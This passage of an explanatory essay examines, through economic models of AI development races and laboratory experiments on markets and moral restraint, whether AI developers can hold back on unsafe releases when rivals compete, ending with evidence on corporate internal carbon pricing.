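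This head-start argument works only for a developer that is ahead of its rivals, since A can't delay an ability that B already sells. Defenders also have to get access, use it quickly and persuade people to install the repairs. If A withholds the model from defenders too, attackers are still delayed by six months, but all 1,000 flaws remain unrepaired when B's model arrives. For some dangers, defenders can repair less in advance. Six months' warning of a model that could help design a pathogen might be enough to improve the screening of DNA orders, but probably not to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

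The argument also gives a cautious developer a reason to stay at the frontier, which may make its rivals hurry.

### Is it pointless to refuse?

A developer that expects full leakage may conclude that it should sell to everyone. According to Dewatripont and Tirole's *The Morality of Markets* (2023), this replacement argument assumes that the supplier cares about harm and judges its own conduct by the consequences. It also assumes that customers prefer the less ethical product, so the supplier loses sales by behaving well. An attacker prefers an AI model without filters, and so might an honest programmer whose requests the filters block by mistake.

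People often infer that fiercer competition must make suppliers behave worse. Dewatripont and Tirole show that this doesn't follow when companies can change their prices freely. If customers switch easily, a safeguard that annoys them costs the company more sales. But competition has also pushed down the profit on each sale, so the company loses less with each customer who leaves. In their model the two effects cancel exactly, and the company keeps adding safeguards until, for each unit sold,

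weight on outsiders × harm avoided by the next safeguard = its cost to the company + its cost to customers

Suppose a filter costs the developer nothing to run, prevents $3 of expected harm to outsiders per unit and causes customers $1 of inconvenience. A developer that gives outsiders' losses half the weight of its own counts the benefit as $1.50, so it installs the filter. It can then cut its price by $1, which leaves customers no worse off. A developer that gives outsiders' losses a quarter of the weight counts the benefit as only $0.75, so it leaves the filter out. Neither decision depends on how easily customers can switch.

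The result holds even for a developer that worries about the harm its lost customers will do elsewhere. The argument that those customers would switch to another developer may therefore be a reason to keep selling, but it is a weak reason to sell an unsafe product. However, the model assumes that the filter inconveniences all customers about equally. A $1 discount won't satisfy an attacker whom the filter stops completely, so the most dangerous users may still leave.

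The result also requires that the company can afford the price cut. If competition has reduced its profit to $0.50 per unit, a $1 discount means selling at a loss. Dewatripont and Tirole find that in this situation very ethical companies and non-profits copy their less ethical rivals. The two economists would rather protect these suppliers from intense competition than weaken competition for everyone. Their result further assumes that the cost of good conduct rises in proportion to sales. Filtering costs may do so, but testing a new model costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million. A developer that loses customers therefore has to recover the cost of testing from fewer sales.

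Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, is more pessimistic because he thinks the weight a company puts on outsiders can itself change. He treats ethical conduct as something owners buy more of when they are richer. If some shoe manufacturers hire children, their costs fall and so does the price of shoes. An owner who refuses then earns less and becomes less willing to give up profit to avoid hiring children. In the filter example, a developer whose profits had shrunk might reduce its weight on outsiders from a half to a quarter and remove the filter.

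Shleifer nevertheless expects competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies demand better conduct. This may be right about child labour, but a catastrophe could happen before societies become rich enough to demand the conduct that would prevent it.

### Races for a single prize

Ordinary competitors can share a market for decades, but some AI researchers expect that the first company or country to build sufficiently powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. If they are right, an AI company would lose much more by holding back than a company in an ordinary market would.

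Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between *n* teams. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams dislike losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses

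*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. With more rivals, its chance of winning is lower, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

When *µ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, lowers those chances to zero and 60%. With *e* back at 1, if two teams learn how capable they both are, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

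These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has no customers and no second place, and it assumes that safety always reduces speed. Still, it suggests that a developer's restraint depends partly on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be, which companies can influence by cooperating or agreeing on aims.

One might expect a large enough catastrophe to frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. The prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, and the AI is safe with probability *π*. If it isn't safe, each player loses *D*, whoever deployed it. When the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

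leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player subtracts one from the other to decide whether leading is better, leaving *πV* − *I*.

Suppose the prize is $1 trillion, deployment costs $0.1 trillion, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion. The leader expects to lose $0.2 trillion and the follower $1 trillion, so both would rather lead even though the leader expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from about $0.11 trillion to $1.22 trillion. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe raises the upper end to $2.33 trillion, so players race at an expected loss over a wider range of prizes.

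The conclusion depends on the replacement argument again, because the follower's payoff assumes that the other player deploys. If both players held back, neither would lose anything, which is better than an expected loss of $0.2 trillion. A player confident that the other would wait would therefore wait too. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they study the decision to start racing, whereas he studies a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will keep advancing.

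Much then depends on whether developers can check that their rivals are holding back. Tan thinks such checks would calm the race while everyone is far from AGI, but could set off a sprint near the end, when a trailing developer sees it is about to lose. Armstrong and colleagues' result about information gives a similar reason for caution.

Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a developer in the same example thinks its own AI would be 90% safe and its rival's only 80% safe. It then believes that leading would cut the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 10 percentage points, which adds $1 trillion to the value it places on going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and cites public arguments by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as examples. Two rivals can each believe their own AI is the safer one, though at most one of them can be right.

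Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, since they don't change the payoffs. Sharing the prize would change them. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 48% of the prize to remove both players' reason to deploy too early. Developers could promise this in advance through a windfall clause, which commits the winner to share exceptional profits, but the promise would reassure only rivals who trusted it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model and proposes a voluntary fund, financed by gains from the race, to speed up safety research until the suicide region closes. The fund would still have to attract the developers who expect to win.

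### When safety and performance conflict less

The conflict between safety and speed may be weaker than in these models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) allows the strength of that conflict to vary. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which prevents disasters. The parameter *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high *θ* means a large safety tax, the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one.

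In one of their cases, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. Doubling its spending on both multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.5*θ*). The odds rise by 19% when *θ* is 0.5 and fall by 29% when it is 2. Raising the price of computing power makes every developer buy less, so it makes AI safer only if *θ* is above 1. If safety is relatively cheap, higher costs across the industry could do harm, because developers would cut back on safety as well as performance.

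Jensen and colleagues note that the safety tax could be low or even negative where only safe products sell well. They give the example of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that crashed often. If AI customers were equally demanding about safety, competition would reward careful developers.

### Customers who pay for safety

An unsafe car endangers the people riding in it, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. A developer can therefore sell protection for these outsiders only if its customers care about them.

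*Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) shows that customers who care about a company's conduct can support good conduct even under intense competition. In the model, some companies sell an ordinary product at cost, and others sell an ethical version at a price that also covers a contribution to a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Customers who care buy the ethical version, and the rest buy the ordinary one. The ethical companies give up no profit, so competition can't force them to stop.

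The amount of protection is too low, however. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $10 and is worth $1 to each of 100 caring customers. Together they value it at $100, but no single customer would pay $10 for it. If all the ethical companies adopted a higher standard, one of them could offer slightly less protection at a lower price, and the caring customers would switch to it, even though they would all have been better off under the higher standard.

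Customers also have to believe the promise. Besley and Ghatak calculate how much a company must earn from its reputation before honesty pays better than cheating. For each dollar of promised protection, customers have to pay at least

(1 − *β* + *qβ*) ÷ *qβ*

dollars, where *q* is the chance of catching a cheat in any year and *β* is how much the company values next year's profit compared with this year's. If *β* is 0.9 and *q* is 50%, the figure is $1.22. If *q* is 1%, it is about $12, and few customers would pay that. A company can raise *q* by inviting outside inspectors, as coffee brands do when they seek Fairtrade certification.

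Catastrophic risk is a difficult case for this theory. Customers notice when a chatbot leaks their data, but they can't see whether its maker has cut the risk of a pandemic from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. A bank may pay more for a model that resists manipulation without caring whether the developer also sells to attackers. People also shop less ethically than they intend to. Besley and Ghatak cite 2005 UK data in which 83% of consumers intended to act ethically regularly, but only around 5% consistently did so when shopping. Safety is a more promising selling point when the same feature protects both customers and everyone else, as with a safeguard that stops an AI agent from breaking into other people's computers while it works.

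### Rivals that copy

A careful developer could also change what its rivals do. In a race to the top, one company adopts a good practice and others follow because customers, employees or governments begin to expect it. If B copies A's safeguards, the users whom A turns away find B's product less useful. In the earlier leakage example, B's product was twice as risky as A's. If copying made it half as risky as A's, leakage would fall from 120% to 30%, even if the same 60% of dangerous use moved to B.

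In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, when prices are fixed and customers dislike safeguards, one supplier's better conduct encourages better conduct by the others. Under the same conditions, a supplier that cuts corners encourages its rivals to do so too. The model therefore offers some theoretical support for the idea that companies might move together, though not necessarily toward better conduct.

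Rivals are more likely to copy a safety measure when copying it is cheap. Suppose company A spends $50 million developing a filter and publishes the method, so that company B can adopt it for $5 million. B will do so if it would otherwise lose more than $5 million in business, or if it expects the government to require the filter soon. A practice that costs B a tenth of its sales every year is much less likely to spread this way. Copying also makes a rival's product safer only if the rival copies the part that works. A rival could publish a similar safety policy and satisfy its customers while leaving its product as dangerous as before.

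Developers could agree on restraint rather than each acting alone. If A and B both added the $4 surcharge, neither would gain customers from the other. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on prices. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how AI companies that cooperate on safety could face legal trouble over price fixing, limits on output and exchanges of sensitive information. An agreement to pause development could look like a limit on output. Felstead argues that the mere risk of a lawsuit may deter useful cooperation, and wants the US government to provide clearer guidance and legal protection. Sharing test methods or accident reports is easier to defend than a joint surcharge, but does less to stop customers from leaving a company that charges for risk.

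### Room to hold back

A company with loyal customers or a large technical lead can afford some restraint even if its rivals don't agree to do the same. Shleifer expects moral pressure to work better on companies with profits to spare, such as Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand. In the earlier surcharge example, A lost only a tenth of its profit when its product was very different from B's.

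Companies can sometimes create room to hold back by specializing. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) finds that a market with many small companies can resist misconduct if those companies respond to new competitors by pursuing niches. Frontier AI has few developers, and they sell general-purpose models for many of the same tasks. A developer might find a niche among hospitals or banks, but that would do little to restrain companies serving everyone else.

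In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer's lead has to be large to improve safety much. If one developer gets a big enough subsidy, its rivals can hardly compete. That developer can then devote its resources to safety, which brings the chance of a disaster close to zero. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduces overall safety. Jensen and colleagues checked by computer that these patterns hold for many combinations of assumptions, but did not prove that the patterns always hold.

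A cautious developer that competes at the frontier to gain influence may therefore make the race more dangerous unless it gets far ahead. Even a large lead only gives it the opportunity to hold back. In the model, the leader spends more on safety because better performance benefits it only by helping it win. If a better AI system also brings in more revenue, the leader may keep improving performance instead.

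### Owners who want more than profit

Shareholders could supply the motive. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that people who pay extra for ethical products may also want the companies they own to behave well. They model a vote between a dirty option and a clean one that earns less. A shareholder votes for the clean option if

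weight on outsiders > profit given up ÷ damage avoided

In their example, the dirty option earns $150 and does $60 of damage, while the clean one earns $100 and does none. A shareholder votes for the clean option only if they value a dollar of harm to outsiders at more than five-sixths of a dollar of profit. Catastrophic risk may be an easier case, because the expected damage can be large compared with the profit. If a restricted release earns a developer $100 million less than an open one but avoids $1 billion of expected harm, any weight above a tenth is enough. But shareholders would have to believe the estimate of harm, and they could easily disagree about it.

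Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, find that shareholder voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about others. Selling shares or boycotting products does so only if everyone cares a good deal. The result for voting requires that shareholders can vote on the decision that matters and that the company is protected against takeovers. Hart and Zingales describe how a bidder interested only in money could buy a clean company cheaply, make it dirty and keep the extra profit. Each small shareholder might sell, knowing that one sale was unlikely to decide the outcome, even if most would have voted against the change. They call this "amoral drift" and note that US takeover law and companies' own defences have reduced the threat.

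In one model, competition can make it easier for shareholders to reject a dirty production method, because it reduces the profit they give up by doing so. Suppose a company can make 100 units at $8 each with a dirty method or at $10 each with a clean one. At a market price of $12, choosing the clean method costs shareholders $200. If competition drives the price down to $9, the clean method loses money, so a company that rejects the dirty one has to close. Closing costs shareholders only the $100 profit they would have made with the dirty method, although managers and workers may fight to keep the company open.

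That example leaves out what rivals do after the company closes. Hart and Zingales raise the case of two companies in a price war, where a clean company's customers might all go to a dirty one. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would otherwise do. For shareholders who care about the outcome, such leakage reduces the benefit of holding back. If rivals would create nine-tenths of the open AI release's risk anyway, the restricted release avoids only $100 million of expected harm, which equals the profit it gives up. Even a shareholder who weighed harm to outsiders equally with profit would then have no reason to prefer the restricted release.

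## Experiments on competition, moral restraint and internal charges

Economic models need assumptions about how much weight people put on harm to outsiders, and whether that weight falls when a rival is ready to make the sale instead. Economists can test both in a laboratory by offering people money to cause real harm, although the sums are small and most participants are students.

### Mice and markets

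The best-known experiment is Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013). In one group, each person made a single choice between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse, after watching a video of mice being gassed. Of 124 people, 46.0% took the money. In another group, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. These pairs played ten rounds, and 72.2% of the 36 sellers were willing to accept €10 or less at least once. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction lowers moral standards. The mice came from laboratories that had no use for them and would otherwise have killed them, but participants learned this only afterwards.

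Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, objected that the sellers had ten chances to give in and the people deciding alone had only one. They ran a new experiment that varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Their 404 decision-makers could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but the experimenters would then not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less at least once:

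| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

When the number of rounds was the same, the market made no significant difference, but repetition raised the share by about 30 percentage points. Most people who made the decision alone ten times changed their minimum price at least once, and their strictest decisions were similar to those of people who decided only once. This fits what psychologists call moral licensing, in which people treat a good deed as permission for a later lapse.

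These figures are based on each person's worst decision. Judged by their typical decisions, about 57% of people gave up the donation over ten rounds, whether or not there was a market. The worst decision may matter more than the typical one for a developer that decides about access with every new model, because a company can't recall a model that others have copied.

The dispute about markets is not settled. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) compared people trading in a market with people deciding alone, and also gave both groups the same number of rounds, in this case four. Each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine. In a market where each person could make one trade per round, 89% gave up a donation for €1.50 or less at least once, compared with 59% of people deciding alone.

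### Paying more to spare a stranger

Falk and Szech's traders could save the mouse only by refusing to trade. An AI developer can also sell a safer product. Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, created markets with this option at the University of Zurich. Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, and ran for 24 rounds. One product cost nothing to make, was worth 50 points to the buyer and took 60 points from a bystander. The other was worth the same to the buyer and harmed nobody, but cost 10 points to make.

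If everyone had cared only about money, they would have traded only the harmful product. Across seven such markets, the harmless product made up 44% of purchases, and its share did not fall significantly over time. By the last rounds, it sold for about 5 points more than the harmful one, so buyers and sellers each bore roughly half the extra cost.

Bartling and Weber then increased competition by adding two sellers. Prices fell and the harmless product's share rose to 54%, but this rise could have been due to chance. They therefore found no sign that competition between sellers made people less responsible. They suggest that buyers became more willing to pay to avoid harming the bystander when prices were lower. Shleifer's argument that competition makes owners poorer and therefore less ethical doesn't account for customers, who have more money left when prices fall.

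Buyers in this market could pay 5 points to spare a stranger a loss of 60, which required valuing the stranger's loss at only a twelfth of their own. Even so, more than half of purchases were of the harmful product, although some late buyers may have had no harmless one left. Presumably far fewer buyers would have paid for a safeguard that cost nearly as much as the harm it prevented.

In some markets, buyers had to click a button to learn which products were harmful. They clicked 73% of the time when it was free and 42% of the time when it cost one point. The harmless product's market share was about 40% in both cases. AI developers' customers have no similarly simple way to learn which products carry catastrophic risk.

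An expanded version of the study, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2013), added markets in China. Chinese participants showed as much concern for others as Swiss participants when making decisions outside a market, but the harmful product was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. The concern people show outside a market is therefore a poor guide to how they will trade.

A responsible seller may even profit from competition. Pigors and Rockenbach (2015), in *Consumer Social Responsibility*, found that responsible production reduced a monopolist's profit. When suppliers competed, responsible suppliers earned significantly more than the others, as long as they did not charge too much. Offering a responsible product helped them win customers from rivals, which a monopolist doesn't have.

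This is encouraging for a developer whose customers are mostly honest and want to avoid harm. It doesn't extend to attackers, because a filtered model is worth less to them, whereas the harmless product in Bartling and Weber's market was worth as much to buyers as the harmful one.

### One question, 45 experiments

The result of a single experiment can depend on details that have little to do with competition. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore invited research teams to design their own online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of these designs, randomly assigning 18,123 people among them. One team measured how much people exaggerated the number of puzzles they had solved. Participants earned £0.10 for each puzzle they reported, and in the competitive version they could win another £0.70 by reporting more than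 a rival. In another design, some participants competed for a £10 prize, and then everyone decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

On average, competition worsened behaviour by 0.086 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the group without competition would behave better than a random person from the competitive group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. Part of the effect may come from four designs in which people dropped out of the two groups at different rates. The average across the other 41 designs was 0.066 standard deviations.

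The effect also varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.169 after accounting for chance, about twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three of every ten reasonable designs. At the usual 5% threshold, seven of the 45 designs showed harm from competition, two showed a benefit and 36 showed no clear effect. A single experiment therefore can't prove that competition corrupts people, or that it doesn't, because its result depends partly on which design was used.

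About half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and only nine measured donations to charity. None asked people to run a company that could harm the public, and the participants were strangers competing online for small sums. The small average effect is good evidence against the idea that any contest makes people much less moral, but much weaker evidence about a contest worth billions of dollars.

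### "Someone else will do it"

Competition can also give people an excuse, even if it doesn't change their values. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested the replacement argument with 16 groups of eight people. Each group had eight mice, and each member could take €10 or refuse it. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, compared with 46.0% of people who decided alone about one mouse. No group saved its mice. The comparison figure again comes from 124 people, so the two mouse papers probably share a control group.

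People who thought their own refusal might save the mice were much less likely to take the money. In Falk and colleagues' model, someone who judges an act by its consequences takes the money if

chance that refusing makes the difference × personal cost of the harm ≤ money gained

A person who would need €50 to accept the deaths of eight mice would refuse €10 if deciding alone. In a group, they would take the €10 if they thought there was at most a 20% chance that everyone else would refuse. But 17.9% of people who were certain that their refusal would make no difference still refused.

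Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between €10 and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% of people in groups where one person taking it was enough to destroy the whole group's donation. In a surprise second round, after participants had learned that someone in their group had destroyed the donation, the share in groups rose to 70.8%. It hardly changed among people deciding alone.

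In another version, the eight members decided in turn and could see what earlier members had done. Of those who went first, 43.3% took the money, about the same as among people deciding alone. Once one member had taken it, nearly all the later ones did too. Of the 17 first movers who refused, only two were in groups whose donation survived. In the second round, the share of first movers who took the money rose to 76.7%. A developer with a technical lead is in a similar position to a first mover. Its leaders may hold back in the hope that others will follow, but one disappointment could change their minds.

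The excuse was unusually accurate in these groups, because after one person had taken the money, further takers did no additional harm. The second AI developer to sell an unfiltered model can't excuse itself completely by pointing to the first, because it may still add to the danger by reaching more attackers or giving them a tool with different strengths.

Ziegler and colleagues tested the replacement argument in a setting closer to an ordinary market. Five buyers and five sellers could make up to 15 trades between them each round, with the profit on each trade falling from €3.80 to €0.20 over the round. In one version, nobody could make more than three trades, so a person who refused to trade reduced the total. In another, any buyer or seller could make all 15, so a refusal changed nothing if the others carried on. The share of participants who tried to make trades that earned them very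 little and cost the charity much more was 32% with the limit and 83% without it. Without the limit, total trade was statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish people would have produced.

A few unscrupulous traders might have been responsible for this, since without a limit they could make all the trades that others refused. To check, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups only of people whose earlier choices showed moderate concern for the charity. These groups behaved just as badly. In another test, traders who saw results from an earlier session in which many people had traded expected others to trade more and traded more themselves. This is a warning to a developer that relies on hiring decent people, because people with ordinary moral concern gave up restraint once it seemed useless.

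### When a norm stops the excuse

People may be less willing to excuse a selfish act on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do it if everyone agrees that the act is wrong. A working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that participants did not use this excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise do so. The published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023), more cautiously describes the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

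Of the 1,022 participants in Ziegler and colleagues' study, 841 rated it socially inappropriate for a person deciding alone to take €1 instead of making a €1.50 donation. People also considered trading about equally inappropriate with or without a limit on trades, so when there was no limit, they broke a norm they still recognized. A public consensus that reckless AI releases are wrong might therefore do little to restrain a developer that expects its rivals to release anyway.

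Discussing the norm may strengthen it. In three laboratory experiments reported in *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior*, Bartling, Valero and colleagues (2024) had participants discuss responsible conduct. Discussion generally made trading more responsible, apparently because people became more confident that others supported it. In a University of Zurich interview, Bartling said that discussion had raised the harmless product's market share in China to nearly 50%, about the Swiss level without discussion.

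The effect shrank sharply when people could choose whether to take part. AI developers also choose which safety forums to join and which commitments to discuss, and the companies that most need persuading may stay away. Governments or large customers could make attendance a condition of doing business, but then the restraint would no longer be entirely voluntary.

### Yale's carbon charge

None of these participants had to pay for the harm they did. An organization that wants its managers to count an external cost can charge them for it. Yale University tried this with the greenhouse gas emissions of its buildings, and *Lessons from first campus carbon-pricing scheme* (Gillingham, Carattini and Esty, 2017) draws on the trial. Yale divided 20 buildings into four groups to compare four incentive schemes, according to a teaching case from SESYNC, an environmental research centre.

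One scheme used information alone. Building Design + Construction's *Yale launches carbon charge pilot program with 20 ‘living laboratories’* explains that building managers would receive details of their buildings' present and past energy use. They would also see what they would owe under a tax set at the social cost of carbon, which is an estimate of the harm that a tonne of emissions does. The scheme tests whether managers respond to a Pigouvian tax that is calculated but not charged.

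Yale's carbon charge prompted people to look for waste, according to the Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition's *Yale Tries a Carbon Tax* (2017). Some residential halls encouraged students to close windows and turn down radiators, and gave prizes to those who saved most. Some managers of other buildings discovered that they were heating and cooling empty rooms, while others installed efficient lights and motion sensors. Managers can easily overlook such cheap savings when somebody else pays the energy bill.

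The trial is much weaker evidence about which form of charge works best. Each of the four schemes covered only about five of the 20 buildings, so one new lighting system could noticeably change a scheme's result. Gillingham also warned that a campus is an easy place for such a trial, because people there are excited to try new things and the charge met no political resistance.

An AI developer could copy Yale's arrangement by charging each product team for the expected external harm of its releases. But Yale could meter a building's energy use, while a developer would have to estimate catastrophic risk, and product teams would have good reason to dispute the estimate. An internal charge also just moves money within the organization, so the owners give up profit only if a team responds by cancelling or restricting something that would have made money. Yale's managers mostly found savings that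 also lowered the energy bill, so the trial did not test whether an organization would accept a large loss.

### From students to a few large companies

Ziegler and colleagues' markets suggest that the number of competitors matters less than whether the others can take over all the refused business. One developer's restraint may therefore count for no more than one student's choice in a group of eight, even though there are only a few frontier developers. Rivals' supply of computing power limits how much ordinary business they can take over, but it hardly limits their ability to serve attackers, because even ten million tokens is a tiny amount for a large developer. If a rival has an equally useful model with weaker safeguards, the cautious developer is like a trader in the market without limits. If no rival has one, the cautious developer's refusal can make a real difference, at least for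 a time.

*Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2024) reports an experiment on two-company markets, which are closer to the AI industry's structure. Each company chose between a product that harmed a third party and one that didn't. Some pairs were allowed to agree on which to sell while still competing on price. An earlier draft of the study reported that permission to coordinate had no significant effect overall on the share of harmless products sold. This gives some reason to doubt that developers would hold back if competition law let them talk to each other.

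The harms in these experiments were small and certain. Someone who took the €10 knew that a mouse would die, whereas a developer can tell itself that the catastrophe will probably never happen. It can combine this with the replacement argument and count very little harm as its own. Falk and colleagues tested for self-serving beliefs by asking uninvolved observers to estimate how likely a person's refusal was to change the outcome. The observers' answers were close to the participants', and both groups greatly overestimated the chance. So the participants weren't exaggerating how useless it was to refuse, but they had only €10 to gain by exaggerating. A company with billions of dollars at stake has a much stronger motive to believe that its restraint is pointless.

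Laboratory participants also act on their own behalf, with money that the experimenters provide, so those who are careful only earn a little less. A careful company may lose investors, or its board may replace the executive who held back. Over several years, competition could therefore change who runs the industry even if it never changed anyone's values, and an experiment lasting an hour or two is too short to show this. Such experiments also leave out some pressures towards restraint. Bartling and Weber kept sellers anonymous so that nobody could build a reputation, whereas an AI company's customers and staff know who it is and can leave if it behaves badly.

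## Companies that priced their own carbon emissions

Yale's trial covered 20 buildings, but large companies have priced their own greenhouse gas emissions for more than two decades. An internal carbon price is a charge or notional cost that a company voluntarily applies to these emissions when making decisions. It is the closest that business has come to imposing Pigou's tax on itself, and the record is long enough to examine whether it changed what companies did.

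### Fees and shadow prices

A company with an internal carbon fee charges each department for the tonnes it emits and usually puts the money into a fund for reducing emissions. The drugmaker Amgen charges its higher-emitting projects $1,000 a tonne, according to EnergyNow (2023). One project in Ireland added $700,000 to the company's sustainability budget, which implies it paid for 700 tonnes.

A company that uses a shadow price adds a notional cost for carbon when it compares possible investments, but doesn't pay that cost to anyone. Suppose a factory can buy a gas boiler for $1 million or an electric one for $1.3 million. They cost the same to run, but the gas boiler will emit 10,000 tonnes more over its life. A shadow price of $20 a tonne adds $200,000 to the gas boiler's notional cost, and it still looks cheaper. At $40 a tonne, the electric boiler looks cheaper, so the company buys it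 and spends an extra $300,000 of real money. Amgen also uses a test of this kind, and considers a greener design reasonable if the extra cost is below $1,600 for each tonne avoided.

A shadow price changes a decision only when the options are otherwise close, and outsiders rarely learn which decisions it changed. A fee is easier to observe, but a profitable department may pay it and keep emitting as before.

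In *Activating the organization for climate mitigation and adaptation*, the business association WBCSD counted 1,753 companies in 56 countries that used an internal carbon price in 2024, 89% more than in 2021. But the news site Trellis reports that fewer than 600 companies told CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' climate data, in its survey that they actually charged a fee that year.

### How the prices compare with the harm

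*Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance* (Lyu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,024 listed companies that answered CDP's survey between 2014 and 2021. Of these, 697 had an internal carbon price and disclosed its level. The median price was $29 a tonne, but a few very high prices raised the average to $49.

In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of harm. By that estimate, the median company was counting about 15% of the harm it caused. With the US government's earlier figure of about $51, the share would be a little over half. The Payne Institute's *Continued Growth in Companies Using Internal Carbon Pricing in 2022* also concludes that most internal prices are too low to reflect accepted views of the cost to society.

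Companies also tended to set lower prices when money changed hands. The median was $33 for shadow prices but $20 to $22 for fees and internal trading schemes. Different companies chose different methods, so this doesn't prove that real charges lead managers to set lower prices. A high price costs a company little if it doesn't emit much, and health care companies had the highest average price, $118, while those in energy, basic materials, technology and utilities averaged $32 to $42.

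Many companies base their carbon price on what they expect to pay for their emissions, not on the harm those emissions cause. In 2021, Volkswagen used a price of about $500 a tonne, taken from the European Union's penalties for carmakers whose new cars emit too much, and applied it only to new cars sold in Europe. Ford used the price of permits in the EU's emissions trading system, then about $32. Hyundai assumed that its price would rise from about $30 to about $100 by 2050, based on forecasts of carbon markets and regulation. It is sensible for a company to budget for a tax it expects to pay, but the government is making it internalize the cost.

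### Prices that follow government policy

If companies set internal carbon prices mostly in anticipation of regulation, those prices should be higher where governments already charge for carbon. *National Climate Policies and Corporate Internal Carbon Pricing* (Bento, Gianfrate and Aldy, 2021) tested this with 380 observations from 2015 to 2017. The study matched companies headquartered in countries with a carbon tax or trading scheme to companies based elsewhere that had similar sizes, boards and industries, and whose home countries had similar wealth and institutions. Companies in countries with a carbon price set an average internal price of $48 a tonne, compared with $22 for their matches. The gap was $16 among companies that earned at least three-quarters of their revenue at home, though the evidence for it was weaker.

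Bento and colleagues describe their sample as highly selected. Of the 1,249 large companies in CDP's data, about 600 said they used an internal price, but only about 140 published it.

Trinks, Mulder and Scholtens (2022), in *External carbon costs and internal carbon pricing*, followed 3,725 companies in 36 countries from 2014 to 2017. They checked whether each company had operations under a carbon tax or trading scheme, wherever its headquarters were. Among observations of companies with an internal carbon price, 51% faced such a charge, compared with 6% of the rest. After allowing for differences such as size and environmental record, they estimate that facing a charge raised the chance of having an internal price by 10 to 13 percentage points, a large effect given that only 12% of all observations involved an internal price.

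Trinks and colleagues measured the gap between each country's emissions target and where its existing policies were heading. A large gap means the country needs tougher rules to meet its target, but companies showed no clear response to it. Trinks and colleagues also found no significant link between the strictness of a country's policies and the level of companies' internal prices. The $27 difference that Bento and colleagues found is therefore less secure than the general finding that policy encourages companies to adopt a price.

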